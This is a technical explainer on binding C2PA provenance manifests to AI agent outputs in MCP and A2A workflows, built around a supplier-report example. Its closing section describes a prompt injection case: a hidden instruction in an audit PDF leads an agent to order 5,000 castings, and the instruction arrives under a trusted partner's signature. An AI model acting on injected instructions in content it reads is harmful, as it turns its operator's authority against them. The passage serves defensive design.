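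Standard JSON has no comments, so the price result can't use this block. Invisible characters after the final brace don't work either, because the JSON grammar allows only spaces, tabs and line breaks there, and a strict parser would reject them. Putting them inside a string would change the data. The individual Internet-Draft *Content Binding* (IETF, 2026) proposes a delimited text block that avoids repurposing Unicode characters, but a block after the final brace would also be invalid JSON.

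### Keeping the manifest outside the content

An external manifest leaves the content unchanged, and its data hash can cover every byte, with no exclusion range. C2PA recommends using one when embedding is impossible, impractical or inappropriate, for instance when a program shouldn't modify an existing asset. The specification still lists `.txt` files as an example where embedding is impossible, although the same version describes the invisible-character method.

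The recipient then needs a way to find the manifest. An image or PDF can contain a link in its XMP metadata, a common format for information about a file. A web server can put the link in an HTTP header, and C2PA recommends serving the manifest from the same origin as the asset. Neither method suits a price result well, because JSON has no XMP and MCP can also run between two local programs without HTTP. Placing the manifest or its address in the message works with or without HTTP.

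MCP has a general metadata field called `_meta`, in which a server can define its own entries. The price tool could return the following result, where the entry under `_meta` is invented for this example:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "{\"unitPrice\": 4.12, \"currency\": \"EUR\"}" }
  ],
  "structuredContent": { "unitPrice": 4.12, "currency": "EUR" },
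  "_meta": {
    "com.example.provenance/c2pa": {
      "covers": "content[0].text",
      "mediaType": "application/c2pa",
      "manifest": "AAA..."
    }
  }
}
```

The `covers` entry specifies which bytes the recipient should hash. The signature should protect this entry too, because otherwise an intermediary could change it to point the check at other text that matches. An agent profile could avoid the problem by setting a fixed rule in advance, such as always binding the first text item.

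A result's metadata seems a better place for the manifest than a separate content item, such as an MCP embedded resource, provided the agent's software keeps the metadata until the check is complete. Agent software commonly passes content items to the model, which doesn't need several kilobytes of encoded signature. Requests also have a `_meta` field, so company A's agent could attach a manifest when it places the order.

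In A2A, the manifest could go in the `metadata` field of a message, artifact or part instead of in a second part of the artifact. A2A agents can also declare extensions, each identified by a web address. An extension could define where the manifest goes and how to hash the content, and the two companies would know before the first task whether both supported it. The manifest should be outside the part whose bytes it covers, so that adding it doesn't alter those bytes.

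Senders must also choose whether to include the manifest or link to it. A link keeps the message small, but the repository holding the manifest must stay online for as long as anyone may want to check the content. Its operator can also see when somebody retrieves a manifest, and perhaps who retrieves it. For business records, it seems safer to send the whole manifest and save it with the content.

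### A binding for each step of the supplier report

The choices below for files follow the specification, while those for messages are inferences from the C2PA and agent protocol formats.

| Step | Hard binding | Place of the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Price result | Data hash of the decoded text item, with no exclusion range | `_meta` in the MCP result |
| 2. Factory photograph | General box hash | Inside the JPEG |
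| 3. Summary from company B | Data hash of the complete text, with no exclusion range | A separate part of the A2A artifact |
| 4. Supplier report | Data hash that excludes the manifest store | Inside the PDF |
| 5. Order | Data hash of the arguments as canonical JSON | `_meta` in the MCP request |

Existing tools can check the factory photograph as long as company A's agent keeps the downloaded file. The agent can encode the JPEG as base64 for a tool call, because decoding restores every byte. Resizing the image to fit a model's limit changes the bytes and would make the check fail, so the agent should check the original first and resize a copy.

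The summary needs a rule for joining its streamed pieces. Company A's agent has to join them in the right order and add nothing, not even a line break, or its hash won't match company B's. If a single binding covers the whole text, the agent can't check any of it until the last piece arrives. If employees at company A later copy the summary into an email, the separate manifest won't be copied with it. Only a manifest embedded with the invisible-character method might be.

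A binding to the order's arguments shows that nobody changed the part number or quantity on the way. It doesn't show whether the request is new, because a second, genuine order for the same castings could have the same arguments. The order needs a unique identifier among its arguments so that the ordering tool can recognise a repeat.

The PDF is the simplest to bind, but its hash covers only the finished report. The program that builds the PDF may recompress the photograph, break the summary into lines and print the price as "€4.12". The bytes of these elements then no longer match their original manifests, so a reader can't check them by hashing parts of the page.

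## Ingredient chains that record an agent's inputs

Company A's program checks each input when it arrives and records the result in an ingredient assertion. The finished PDF's manifest can therefore describe the inputs even though the PDF no longer contains their original bytes. Chains of ingredient assertions link a finished output back to the manifests of its listed inputs.

### What an ingredient assertion contains

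Version 3 of the assertion, labelled `c2pa.ingredient.v3`, requires a relationship for every ingredient. If it links to the ingredient's manifest, it must also contain validation results. Company A's program might record company B's summary like this, with each result shortened to its code:

```text
"c2pa.ingredient.v3__1": {
  "relationship": "componentOf",
  "dc:title": "Audit summary",
  "dc:format": "text/plain",
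  "activeManifest": { "url": "-> company B's manifest", "hash": "6be1..." },
  "claimSignature": { "url": "-> its claim_signature",  "hash": "a940..." },
  "validationResults": {
    "activeManifest": {
      "success": [ "claimSignature.validated",
                   "signingCredential.trusted",
                   "assertion.dataHash.match" ],
      "informational": [],
      "failure": []
    },
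    "ingredientDeltas": []
  }
}
```

The `activeManifest` field gives the address and hash of company B's whole manifest, which company A's program copies into the report's manifest store. The `claimSignature` field gives the address and hash of that manifest's signature alone. Earlier versions of the ingredient assertion had no separate signature hash. C2PA introduced version 3 so that validation would still work after redaction, which changes the manifest's hash but not the signature's.

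The validation results must include every success, informational and failure code that company A's program obtained. A failure doesn't prevent the program from using the ingredient. C2PA treats a recorded failure as an explicit statement that somebody acknowledged the error and decided to proceed, and it wants programs to warn that person prominently so that the decision is informed. An agent may run with nobody watching, so its operator has to set the rules in advance. Company A could let its agent finish a report without a photograph that failed validation, but stop it from placing an order based on a price that failed.

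The `ingredientDeltas` list covers manifests further down the chain and contains only results that differ from those an earlier program recorded. For example, if the supplier's editing program accepted the camera's certificate and company A's program later rejects it, the rejection is added to this list. The list is empty for the summary because none of company B's own inputs had a manifest.

Optional fields include a title, a thumbnail and a description. The `data` field can point to content embedded in the manifest or to a web address with a hash. If a program used only part of an ingredient, such as pages 12 to 15 of the audit, it should identify that part in a `regionOfInterest` entry.

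Hashes link these records. The report's claim contains the hash of the ingredient assertion, which contains the hash of company B's manifest, and that manifest would contain the hashes of any ingredient manifests of its own. Company A's signature on the claim therefore makes later changes to any part of the recorded history detectable.

### Parents, components and inputs

C2PA defines three relationships between an ingredient and the new asset:

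| Relationship | Meaning | Required action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parentOf` | The asset is a version of the ingredient | `c2pa.opened` | A camera original and its cropped copy |
| `componentOf` | The ingredient is one part of the asset | `c2pa.placed` | The photograph in the report |
| `inputTo` | A computation, such as an AI model, used the ingredient to make or change the asset | None | The prompt for the summary |

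Most of what an agent reads can be recorded as an `inputTo` ingredient. C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how to record a "generation recipe" this way. Each prompt and reference image becomes a separate `inputTo` ingredient. Settings such as the random seed have no file, so the program embeds them as JSON. The paper offers guidance on version 2.4 and adds no requirements.

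Version 2.4 also adds an assertion, `c2pa.ai-disclosure`, with fields for the model's type, name and identifier. Company B could use it in place of one custom field in the earlier sample manifest. The white paper's example still puts the model's version inside the name ("ExampleDiffusion v4").

A developer can easily record the wrong relationship. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading ingredients*, the Initiative's software uses `componentOf` if the developer doesn't specify one. A prompt added without a relationship would then appear in the record as part of the finished document.

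### The supplier report as a graph

The graph below runs backwards from the order. It shows a case in which the price tool signs its results and the supplier cropped the photograph before publishing it.

```text
order request (company A)
|-- inputTo ------- price result (price tool)
`-- inputTo ------- supplier report, PDF (company A)
    |-- inputTo ------- price result (the same manifest)
    |-- inputTo ------- instructions to company A's agent   [no manifest]
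    |-- componentOf --- factory photograph (supplier)
    |   `-- parentOf ------ camera original (camera)
    `-- componentOf --- summary (company B)
        |-- inputTo ------- audit.pdf                       [no manifest]
        |-- inputTo ------- prompt                          [no manifest]
        `-- inputTo ------- language model L                [no manifest]
```

C2PA's definitions clearly make the photograph a component, but the other choices depend on what company A's software does. The summary is a component if the program copies company B's text into the report unchanged. If company A's model rewrites the text, the summary becomes an input, and the manifest no longer shows which sentences came from it. The price is an input because only a figure taken from the JSON result appears on the page, not the result itself.

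An action can also record where in the document a change took place. In an example from C2PA's white paper, a program points to paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section of a PDF with structural tags. Company A's program could mark the paragraphs it took from company B in the same way. A reader could then find the borrowed text, but would still have to trust company A to have reproduced it accurately.

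The report and the price are both inputs to the order, because the model that produced its part number and quantity had read them. The order is neither a version of the report nor a document that contains it. The price result appears twice in the graph but needs only one manifest, so there are six manifests in all.

If the ordering tool belongs to the supplier, sending this whole graph with the order would let the supplier read the prompt for the audit summary and see which company wrote it. Company A could instead identify the report by its hash and an access-controlled web address in the `data` field, without copying any of the manifests behind it.

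### How a validator checks the chain

A validator that receives the complete graph starts with the order's manifest. Under version 2.3 of the specification, it reads the ingredient assertions, follows each link to an earlier manifest and repeats the process until it finds no more links. It lists the manifests and the redacted assertions separately as it goes, then checks every manifest it listed.

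C2PA provides two ways to make this check. In the full method, the validator compares the hash of the ingredient's signature, then verifies the signature, its time-stamp, the certificate's revocation status and the remaining assertions. It must use this method for any manifest with redactions. The faster method compares only the hash of the whole manifest, and C2PA describes it as suitable when the validator trusts the results the previous program recorded. An ordering tool that used the faster method would rely on company A having checked company B's signature properly.

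Both methods omit the ingredient's hard binding, because the validator doesn't have the original bytes. The only evidence that the summary's text matched company B's hash is the `assertion.dataHash.match` code that company A's program recorded. If that program changed a sentence after the check, the order's validator wouldn't detect the change. A recipient who doesn't want to depend on company A needs the original summary and its manifest.

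Validation doesn't fail when an ingredient has no manifest. Under version 2.3, the validator reports `ingredient.unknownProvenance` as an informational code, but omits it for `inputTo` ingredients. C2PA's white paper describes the code as applying to inputs too, so validators may differ in how they handle them.

If the manifest was already broken when company A's program added it, later validators return the recorded failure with their own results. If someone damages the manifest afterwards, the hash no longer matches, and the validator rejects the ingredient's claim with a code such as `ingredient.manifest.mismatch`. If someone deletes the manifest, the link has no target, and the validator rejects the claim with a code such as `ingredient.manifest.missing`.

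### Deciding what counts as an input

C2PA's examples of inputs are mostly prompts, settings, reference images, models and training data. Agents also read pages they don't need, follow standing instructions, use notes from earlier work and change their plans. One workable rule, suggested here but not part of the standard, is to list everything the software gave the model in the call that produced the output.

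Suppose company A's agent opens a web page about casting alloys and uses none of it. The page still belongs on the list if the software passed its text to the model, because nobody can show that the model ignored the text, and hidden instructions in a page may affect the output without appearing in it. If the software downloaded the page but never passed it to the model, the page can stay off the list.

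The system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to the model, is an input under the same rule. C2PA's white paper warns that prompts may contain personal data and asks programs to obtain the author's consent before embedding them. For a confidential system prompt, company A could record only a hash and a restricted address. An auditor could later confirm which version the model received, but the hash wouldn't protect a prompt short enough to guess.

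A note from an earlier session is harder to trace. The agent may have saved "S-118 delivered late in March" after reading an invoice, or because a model made a mistake. If the software signed the note when saving it, the note can enter the chain with its own manifest and inputs. Otherwise, company A can embed the note with its date. Readers can then see what the model received, but not where the information came from.

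A tool result may also affect only the agent's plan. For example, a stock tool shows that part C-39 is unavailable, so the agent looks up the price of C-40 instead. The stock result doesn't appear in the agent's report, and the software may not have included it in the model call that generated the text. Without it, though, the agent would have ordered a different part. C2PA's phrase "led to the creation or modification" of the asset seems broad enough to cover the result, and the order's manifest seems the best place to record it.

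*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent security, supports recording such results. It distinguishes a delegation graph, which shows who passed authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which shows where content came from. The provenance graph includes system instructions, memory entries and tool outputs. Surapani and colleagues argue that software should use both graphs before a tool call to decide whether the agent has the necessary authority and whether the content that prompted the action is allowed to trigger it. Software can't make the second decision about the order if the stock result is missing.

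### How quickly manifest stores grow

Copying every earlier manifest into each new store can make the history larger than the content. Suppose every output has three signed inputs and the chain goes back four levels. Without sharing, the final store contains:

```text
1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 manifests
121 x 10 KB         = about 1.2 MB
```

The 10 kilobytes per manifest is an assumption, and a fifth level would bring the total to 364 manifests and about 3.6 megabytes.

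The final manifest would probably exceed 10 kilobytes by itself. Its three ingredient assertions must include a delta entry for each of the 117 signed links further down. In C2PA's example, the address in such an entry is about 100 bytes long, so the addresses alone would take up more than 11 kilobytes.

Shared inputs greatly reduce the total. Before copying a manifest, a program compares its identifier and hash with those already in the store and skips exact duplicates. If two copies differ only in their redactions, the program keeps one copy with both sets of redactions applied. In the most favourable version of the example, each level has only three different outputs, and every output uses all three from the level below. The store then holds 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13 manifests, or about 130 kilobytes. Agents that repeatedly consult the same price list or company policy would get some of this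 benefit, but only if the tool sends the same signed result each time, because a new signature creates a new manifest.

External storage keeps the messages small but doesn't shorten the history. If each of the 121 outputs in the unshared tree kept its own complete store, the stores would hold 547 manifest copies in total. A repository that saved each manifest once would hold 121.

Redacting an ingredient assertion can remove a whole branch. A program can redact assertions only in its inputs' manifests, not in its own, so in the unshared tree redacting one ingredient assertion removes 13 manifests.

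A program can also leave out an input's manifests when it first adds the input. For this case, C2PA's white paper describes a source-type label on the ingredient, so that a program that prunes or summarises a branch can still record that the branch contained AI-generated content. An ingredient can't have both this label and a link to its manifest. Company A could archive the full store and send out a shortened version, but outside readers would have to trust its account of everything it removed.

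### Inputs that are missing from the list

Suppose company B's agent also gave its model a news article about the supplier, but company B left the article out of the manifest. Company A's validator would still report a valid manifest, because it can check only the inputs that company B listed, and the signature doesn't show that the list is complete.

The `allActionsIncluded` field doesn't solve this, because it covers actions and an `inputTo` ingredient doesn't require an action. Company B could truthfully set the field to "true" and still omit the article. A program can also easily hide a broken manifest by listing the ingredient as though it never had a manifest, and validators don't treat that as a failure.

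Company A can check part of the list itself because it knows which PDF and prompt it sent. It can look for both among company B's ingredients and compare their hashes if company B recorded them. A tool that logs the results it signs could provide a similar check on its own output. But neither check would reveal an unsigned article from the open web.

Software can also compile the list from the data it passes to the model, so the model cannot omit or invent an input. An agent profile could then require a signed statement that the list is complete. Company B could still lie, but as with a false model name, company A would have the signed statement as evidence.

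An ingredient list can also include items that don't belong. Anyone with a copy of the price tool's signed result can name it as an ingredient of an unrelated report. The signature remains valid, even though the tool's operator never agreed to that use.

### A second signature on links between companies

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, August 2026) proposes a stronger record of who gave work to whom. Its records aren't Content Credentials, but they raise the same question of who has to sign a link.

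In this paper, a parent is the company that delegates work, and a child is the company that accepts it. The link between them belongs to the delegation graph, so it runs in the opposite direction from the content. Company A is the parent because it ordered the summary from company B, even though that summary becomes an ingredient of company A's report.

The system that runs company B's agent, not the language model, hashes the released output and signs the record. The agent never holds the key. For a link between companies, both sign the same data:

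```text
edge = ( purpose label, H(A's record), B's record )
link = ( Sign(key A, edge), Sign(key B, edge) )
```

Company B's record includes the hash of its output, an expiry time and a random number that helps detect reuse. Company A therefore signs after company B has produced the summary but before the record is complete.

Liu and Yu assume that an attacker may control the language model, the tool responses and the network. They trust the system that runs the agent, the software that checks the records and a registry that admits only authorised companies. They also consider what happens if an attacker steals company B's key.

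With an ordinary signed chain, the attacker can hash any company's visible record and sign a new record that names that company as the parent, and the new record passes every check. The co-signed design rejects it because company A's signature is missing. Liu and Yu prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who has only company B's key has a negligible chance of creating such a link. The design doesn't protect against an attacker who has both keys, and someone with company B's key can still rewrite a series of records that are all company B's.

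The researchers tested their verifier on 27,000 altered chains from the two single-signature designs and the co-signed one, and it rejected all of them. They describe this as a check of the implementation, since the tests used a fixed set of known attacks and didn't measure how secure the design is.

They also built a small workflow similar to steps 1 and 3 of the supplier example. A parent agent found a child agent through A2A, the child called an MCP tool, and a local language model wrote the output. All 30 tasks with co-signatures passed verification, and a forged claim made with only the child's key failed. These tasks averaged 813.1 milliseconds, compared with 770.8 without evidence, and the evidence added 2,096 bytes. The simpler signed chain was slower, at 826.2 milliseconds, although it needs one fewer signature. With only 30 tasks per setup, ordinary variation probably explains much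 of these differences.

In a separate test on three Amazon servers, issuing the evidence for a link took an average of 3.7 milliseconds and verifying it took 5.0. These figures exclude encrypted connections, a managed key service and the language model. Neither test involved independent companies or covered streamed output.

The parent must also be online when the child finishes. If company A refuses to sign or doesn't respond in time, the delegation fails. Liu and Yu recommend the simpler chain for work inside one company and co-signatures for links between companies.

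A similar signature could strengthen the `actedFor` field in the sample manifest, where company B can currently name any customer. A C2PA claim has only one claim signature, so company A's signature would have to go in an assertion, perhaps CAWG's identity assertion. That signature would confirm that company A ordered this summary. But company A doesn't see what company B's agent reads, so its signature can't confirm that the list of inputs is complete, and the news article could still be missing from it.

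## Trust lists and what a trusted signature shows

Anyone can make a certificate with the name "Company B" on it, so a validator counts a signature as trusted only if the certificate comes from an authority on its trust list. The authorities on the C2PA Trust List issue signing certificates to products that have passed an assessment. Company A may also want to know which copy of an agent did the work, who runs it and on whose behalf it acted.

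### From a product to a trusted result

For its summaries to count as trusted, company B first submits its summary software to the C2PA Conformance Program, which opened on 4 June 2025. The programme covers generators, validators and certificate authorities. C2PA says that products must meet the specification and a set of security requirements, and that certificate authorities must follow a certificate policy. A generator also receives an assurance level, currently no higher than 2, which rates how well it protects its key and the software that uses the key.

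A product that passes goes on a public list, and a certificate authority on the C2PA Trust List can then issue it a certificate. Company B's software signs each claim with the matching private key and should get a time-stamp for each signature. C2PA keeps a separate list of time-stamp authorities (C2PA, 2025).

Company A's validator follows this path from the signature back to an authority on its trust list. It uses the time-stamp to confirm that company B's software signed before the certificate expired. It may also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, meaning withdrawn it early, usually because someone has stolen or misused the key.

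By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed the assessment, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, according to C2PA's deployment guidance. The guidance warns buyers about a queue for assessment and notes that other products may claim to meet the specification without being assessed.

A company can avoid the queue by signing with someone else's product. IPTC (2026), the press standards body, lists seven assessed commercial products that newsrooms can build into their own systems. A company that runs agents could presumably do the same, but the certificate would then identify the supplier's product.

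### Well-formed, valid and trusted

C2PA defines three levels of assurance, each of which includes the one above it in this table:

| State | What the validator has established | What may still be wrong with company B's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The record has the structure the specification requires | Someone may have changed the text or the record |
| Valid | The signature and hashes also match | An impostor may have signed it |
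| Trusted | The certificate also leads to an authority on the validator's list | The text or the statements about it may be false |

An agent that accepts every "valid" manifest would accept one that an impostor signed with a home-made certificate. Developers can easily make this mistake because "valid" sounds like a final verdict.

C2PA's software kit reports only "invalid", "valid" or "trusted". According to its documentation on docs.rs, "invalid" may also appear when a developer has turned validation off. Software that receives "invalid" therefore needs the detailed codes to distinguish a damaged manifest from an unchecked one.

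Whether a signature is trusted also depends on the list in use. If company A adds company B's own certificate authority to its list, company A's program will record `signingCredential.trusted` in the report's ingredient assertion. An ordering tool with a different list might not trust the same signature. If the tool uses the faster ingredient check, which relies on earlier results, it will accept company A's choice of authorities without checking that list.

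### The 2026 security study

A team led by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, published a preprint criticising this system in detail in April 2026 and revised it in June. Golaszewski and colleagues analysed version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They used formal methods, describing the core protocols mathematically and using software to search for ways an attacker could make the parties disagree. They also tested real validators with altered files and files with revoked certificates.

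The researchers judged C2PA against five goals. Two are C2PA's own: validators should detect changes to a claim and to the parts of the file that its hash covers. The researchers added three more goals, that the generator and validator should agree on the time-stamp, that conforming validators should agree with one another, and that validators should detect a change to any bit of the file.

They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five goals, though they don't fault its hash functions or signature algorithms. All five goals fail at once only if an attacker has a compromised signing key. Validators may keep accepting such a key because the specification doesn't require them to check for revocation. Problems with time-stamps and disagreements between validators can arise without a stolen key.

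Golaszewski and colleagues also criticise the assessment as largely self-reported, with no examination of a product's functions or source code and no defined security requirements for validators. C2PA's deployment guidance, by contrast, calls a listing an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly. The researchers examined an early version of the programme, so its procedures may have changed since.

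C2PA doesn't appear to have published a reply. The researchers say version 2.3 addressed some of their concerns but version 2.4 addressed none. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures and legal evidence. Letting an agent spend money because a signature is valid seems close to that category.

### Time-stamps that anyone can replace

To get a time-stamp, a program sends a hash of its signature to a time-stamp authority. The authority signs this hash together with the current time:

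```text
signature  = Sign(k, claim)
time-stamp = Sign(k_tsa, ( H(signature), time ))
```

The program makes the signature before the time-stamp, so nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. Anyone who has the manifest can remove the time-stamp, get a new one for the same hash from an authority and insert it, and the signature still verifies. The researchers did this with a signed image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

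An honest time-stamp authority stamps only the current time, so an attacker can normally make a record look newer but not older. To pass off an old price as current, an intermediary could keep the price tool's signed result from March and get a new time-stamp in October. Company A could then mistake the October date for the date of the price. An attacker could also remove the time-stamp, and the manifest would stop validating once the certificate expired.

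The study suggests recording the time in a signed assertion. The price tool could write the lookup time into a created assertion, and company A's agent could use that time to decide whether the price is recent enough. The ingredient format should also help, because once company A's program has recorded the hash of the tool's signature block, which contains the time-stamp, replacing the time-stamp later would change the hash.

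Time-stamps are supposed to let validators check old signatures indefinitely, but some signed files have already stopped validating. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They note that US rules require some bodies to keep election records for 22 months and certain financial records for 25. Company A would be wise to save each supplier report with its validation report and the trust list the validator used.

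### Revoked certificates and disagreeing validators

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. It permits them only through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which a validator queries the issuer's server about one certificate. The issuer can therefore see which certificate someone is checking, and perhaps who is checking it. An outside authority could thus see how often company A consults a particular price tool.

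The usual alternative is a certificate revocation list, a file of all the certificates an authority has withdrawn. A validator downloads the whole list and searches it locally, so the authority doesn't learn which certificate is being checked. C2PA forbids these lists. Golaszewski and colleagues consider this a mistake because the lists offer much better privacy than OCSP.

A signer can also store an OCSP response inside the manifest, so the validator doesn't need to make a network request. But the response dates from around the time of signing, so if the issuer discovers a week later that the signing key was stolen, the stored response will still show the certificate as good.

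Disagreements between validators would cause problems for agents even without an attacker. In the study, one validator accepted an image that another rejected, and some tools disagreed on whether AI had generated an image. The researchers blame missing version information, permissive rules and the lack of source-code checks. A person who sees two different answers can investigate, but in the supplier example, company A's agent might accept a price and build an order on it before the ordering tool rejects the same manifest.

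Companies could agree on validator settings and trust lists in an agent profile. According to docs.rs' *encypher-c2pa 1.0.0*, Encypher's validator library makes no network requests and always produces the same report for the same asset, trust lists and validation time. Because it works offline, it reads revocation information only from responses stored in the manifest, so it will miss later revocations.

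### The Nikon and Pixel forgeries

On 4 September 2025, Nikon confirmed a flaw in the signing function it had released for its Z6 III camera eight days earlier. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could produce a signed picture from another camera's image data. He later got a Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

Nikon suspended the service, which stopped new cameras from joining, and told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. But according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner next synchronised it with Nikon's cloud service. C2PA's software kit could check for revocation, but the available validation tools didn't do so by default. When someone turned the check on, Horshack's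 forgeries failed validation.

Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November 2025, later tested one of these images with two conforming validators. Adobe's Inspect tool reported a valid signature and Verifieddit reported an invalid one, but neither reported the revocation.

The case also shows that a revocation date cannot always separate reliable signatures from unreliable ones. C2PA's specification uses time-stamps to establish whether a program signed while its certificate was valid and not revoked. This works when a thief steals a key on a known day, because earlier signatures remain good. Nikon's flaw existed from the release of the feature, so an image time-stamped before the revocation was no more trustworthy than a later one. Nikon therefore told its users that none of the earlier credentials could serve as proof of provenance. Similarly, if company B discovered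 that its agent's software had recorded the wrong model since June, it would have to disown every summary since then, including the accurate ones.

*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) presents an AI-generated image with apparently genuine credentials from Google's Pixel Camera app, which is rated Assurance Level 2.

A phone or camera has a narrow function to protect, which is signing what came from its own sensor. Agent software has no sensor and usually runs on a server whose operator can change the program, the model and the inputs. An assessor who wanted similar assurance would therefore have to treat the operator as a possible attacker.

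### What a certificate for an agent would name

An assessor could test, for example, whether an agent's signing software keeps its key away from the language model, records the model it actually called and compiles the input list itself. These functions stay the same from one task to the next, but the quality of the agent's summaries varies with the model, the instructions and the document. A conformance programme for agents should therefore probably certify the software that records and signs, but not the agent's judgement.

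Company A may need to identify more than the product. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for agents, separate four kinds of non-human identity: the model, the configured agent, the running workload and the delegated authority. The table adds the product, which C2PA certifies, and the operator:

| What is identified | In the supplier example | Possible evidence |
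|---|---|---|
| Product | The summary software | C2PA signing certificate |
| Model | Language model L | Hash of the model file, or a receipt from its provider |
| Configured agent | The software with its system prompt and permitted tools | Hash of the system prompt, or a signed agent card |
| Running instance | The process that handled task-31 | Short-lived workload certificate |
| Operator | Company B | Certificate for an organisation |
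| Party it acts for | Company A | Signed authorisation from company A |

These identities can change independently. Company B could run a thousand copies of the same configured agent, or keep one copy running while it replaces the model. Company A might want the operator's name for its contract, but someone investigating a suspected break-in on one server would need to identify the instance.

SPIFFE, a standard outside C2PA, already defines short-lived certificates for running instances of programs. Its reference software, SPIRE, checks a program before issuing one. It can check, for example, the user account, the hash of the program's container image and information from the cloud provider. SPIFFE can use X.509, the same certificate format as C2PA, but an ordinary C2PA validator wouldn't trust these certificates unless its operator had added their issuer. A certificate that lasts an hour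 reduces the harm from a stolen key and makes revocation less important, but every signature would then need a time-stamp to remain valid after the certificate expires.

The certificate in a C2PA signature identifies a product. Recipients must trust the signer for the agent's name in `softwareAgent` and for any task identifier or instance number in a custom assertion. C2PA therefore binds a specific agent's identity to its output only in a weak sense, although Otsuka and colleagues claim that this binding lets recipients verify which agent produced the output.

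If company B and a competitor both sign through the same commercial service, the certificates on their summaries could name the same product. Company A would then have to rely on other statements in the manifest to tell the summaries apart. The claim is more plausible if company B has its own assessed software and a separate key for each instance, but the certificate still doesn't identify the system prompt or model behind a particular text.

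Many organisations don't separate their agents in this way. A survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues found that only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. API keys grant access and don't sign manifests, but if a company's agents shared signing keys the same way, a signature wouldn't show which agent had made it.

### A second signature for the operator

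In version 1.4, C2PA based trust on the identity of the signer, an "actor" that could be a person, a service or a device, and could be anonymous. The current version bases trust on the claim generator, and C2PA recommends CAWG's identity assertion for naming people and organisations.

An identity assertion contains a list of other assertions in the manifest, with their hashes, and a signature over that list. The party that signs it uses a certificate of its own, separate from the claim generator's. If the list includes the hard binding, nobody can move the signature to a different text without breaking it. CAWG allows several identity assertions in one manifest, so company B's summary could contain two:

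```text
claim, signed by the summary software
|-- c2pa.hash.data
|-- c2pa.actions.v2
|-- com.company-b.agent-task
|-- cawg.identity       company B signs the hashes of all three above
`-- cawg.identity__1    company A signs the hashes of c2pa.hash.data
                        and com.company-b.agent-task
```

The first identity signature names the operator, which the product certificate may not do. The second confirms that company A ordered the work. CAWG says that readers should generally take such a signature as evidence that the named party authorised the content or helped make it.

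News publishers already use this division. The tool signs the manifest, and the publisher signs an identity assertion. The publisher's certificate costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year, according to IPTC. IPTC maintains a list of verified news publishers, and CAWG requires compliant validators to support it. IPTC checks that a publisher produces news but does not judge whether the news is good or true. A list of companies that operate agents could work the same way.

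IPTC knows of only one assessed commercial product, from Trufo, with built-in support for the method IPTC recommends. The second signature means less when signing is automated. A publisher's editor might approve a story before the organisation signs it, but company B's server would probably sign thousands of summaries without anyone reading them. If the agent's software could use both keys freely, an attacker could forge both signatures with one break-in. A separate signing service with its own rules would make the operator's signature stronger evidence.

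### A central list or one for each receiver

A central list works well when the parties have not dealt with each other before. Company A may not know the maker of the camera that took the factory photograph, but it can accept the camera's certificate because C2PA has accepted the authority that issued it. If C2PA removes an authority from the list, validators stop trusting new certificates from that authority once they update their copies.

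The case for a central list is weaker for the price tool and company B. Company A chose both suppliers and probably has contracts with them. It could get their certificates directly and accept only those, which would also exclude every other product on the C2PA list. The ordering tool could likewise keep a list of customers who may place orders. C2PA expects all validators to recognise its list but allows them to add to it.

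Local lists take more work to maintain as the number of companies grows. If 50 companies all exchange work and each decides separately whether to trust the other 49, they have to make 2,450 decisions and repeat them whenever a key changes. Each receiver would also have to find out about stolen keys by itself. A sector list, such as one for the suppliers and buyers in an industry, would let companies share this work without having to depend on C2PA's programme.

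Self-hosted agents fit the central model badly. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) and run it with open-source agent software. An assessor can examine the published software, but each user can change a copy before running it. If all copies shared a signing key, any user could sign anything with it, and revoking it would affect every user. With separate keys, one user's key could be revoked without affecting the others, but a signature still wouldn't show that the user had left the software unchanged.

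The owner of a self-hosted agent could instead sign as an operator, and customers could add the owner to their own trust lists. Customers could then use the signature to identify the company responsible for the agent, but not as evidence that an outside body had tested the software. For a small company with a few regular customers, this seems more realistic than waiting for an assessment. It wouldn't help new customers who have no reason to trust the owner.

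In the supplier example, company A would probably do best to use the C2PA list for the photograph, its own list for the price tool and company B, and identity assertions where it needs an operator's name. It should record which list led to each "trusted" result, because a later reader may treat a camera maker's certificate differently from one that company A approved itself.

### Instructions inside trusted content

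A trusted manifest doesn't make it safe for an agent to follow instructions in the content. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material that an agent will read, hoping the model will treat it as a command. The factory photograph might contain a sign with such text, or the audit PDF might contain it in white letters on a white page. Signing these files doesn't remove the text, and the hash makes any later change to it detectable.

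An honest company can also pass on an attack under its own signature. Suppose the audit contains a hidden instruction to order 5,000 castings at once, and company B's model includes it in the summary as a recommendation. Company B's software signs the summary correctly, and company A's validator reports it as trusted. The attacker's instruction therefore reaches company A under the signature of a partner it has good reason to believe.

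Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about agent identity in general. An agent can authenticate correctly and then immediately act outside its mandate, because a prompt injection has changed its goals or the model has made a mistake. They also describe the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate access that an attacker tricks into using that access against the wrong target. Company A's own agent would be a confused deputy if it placed the order.

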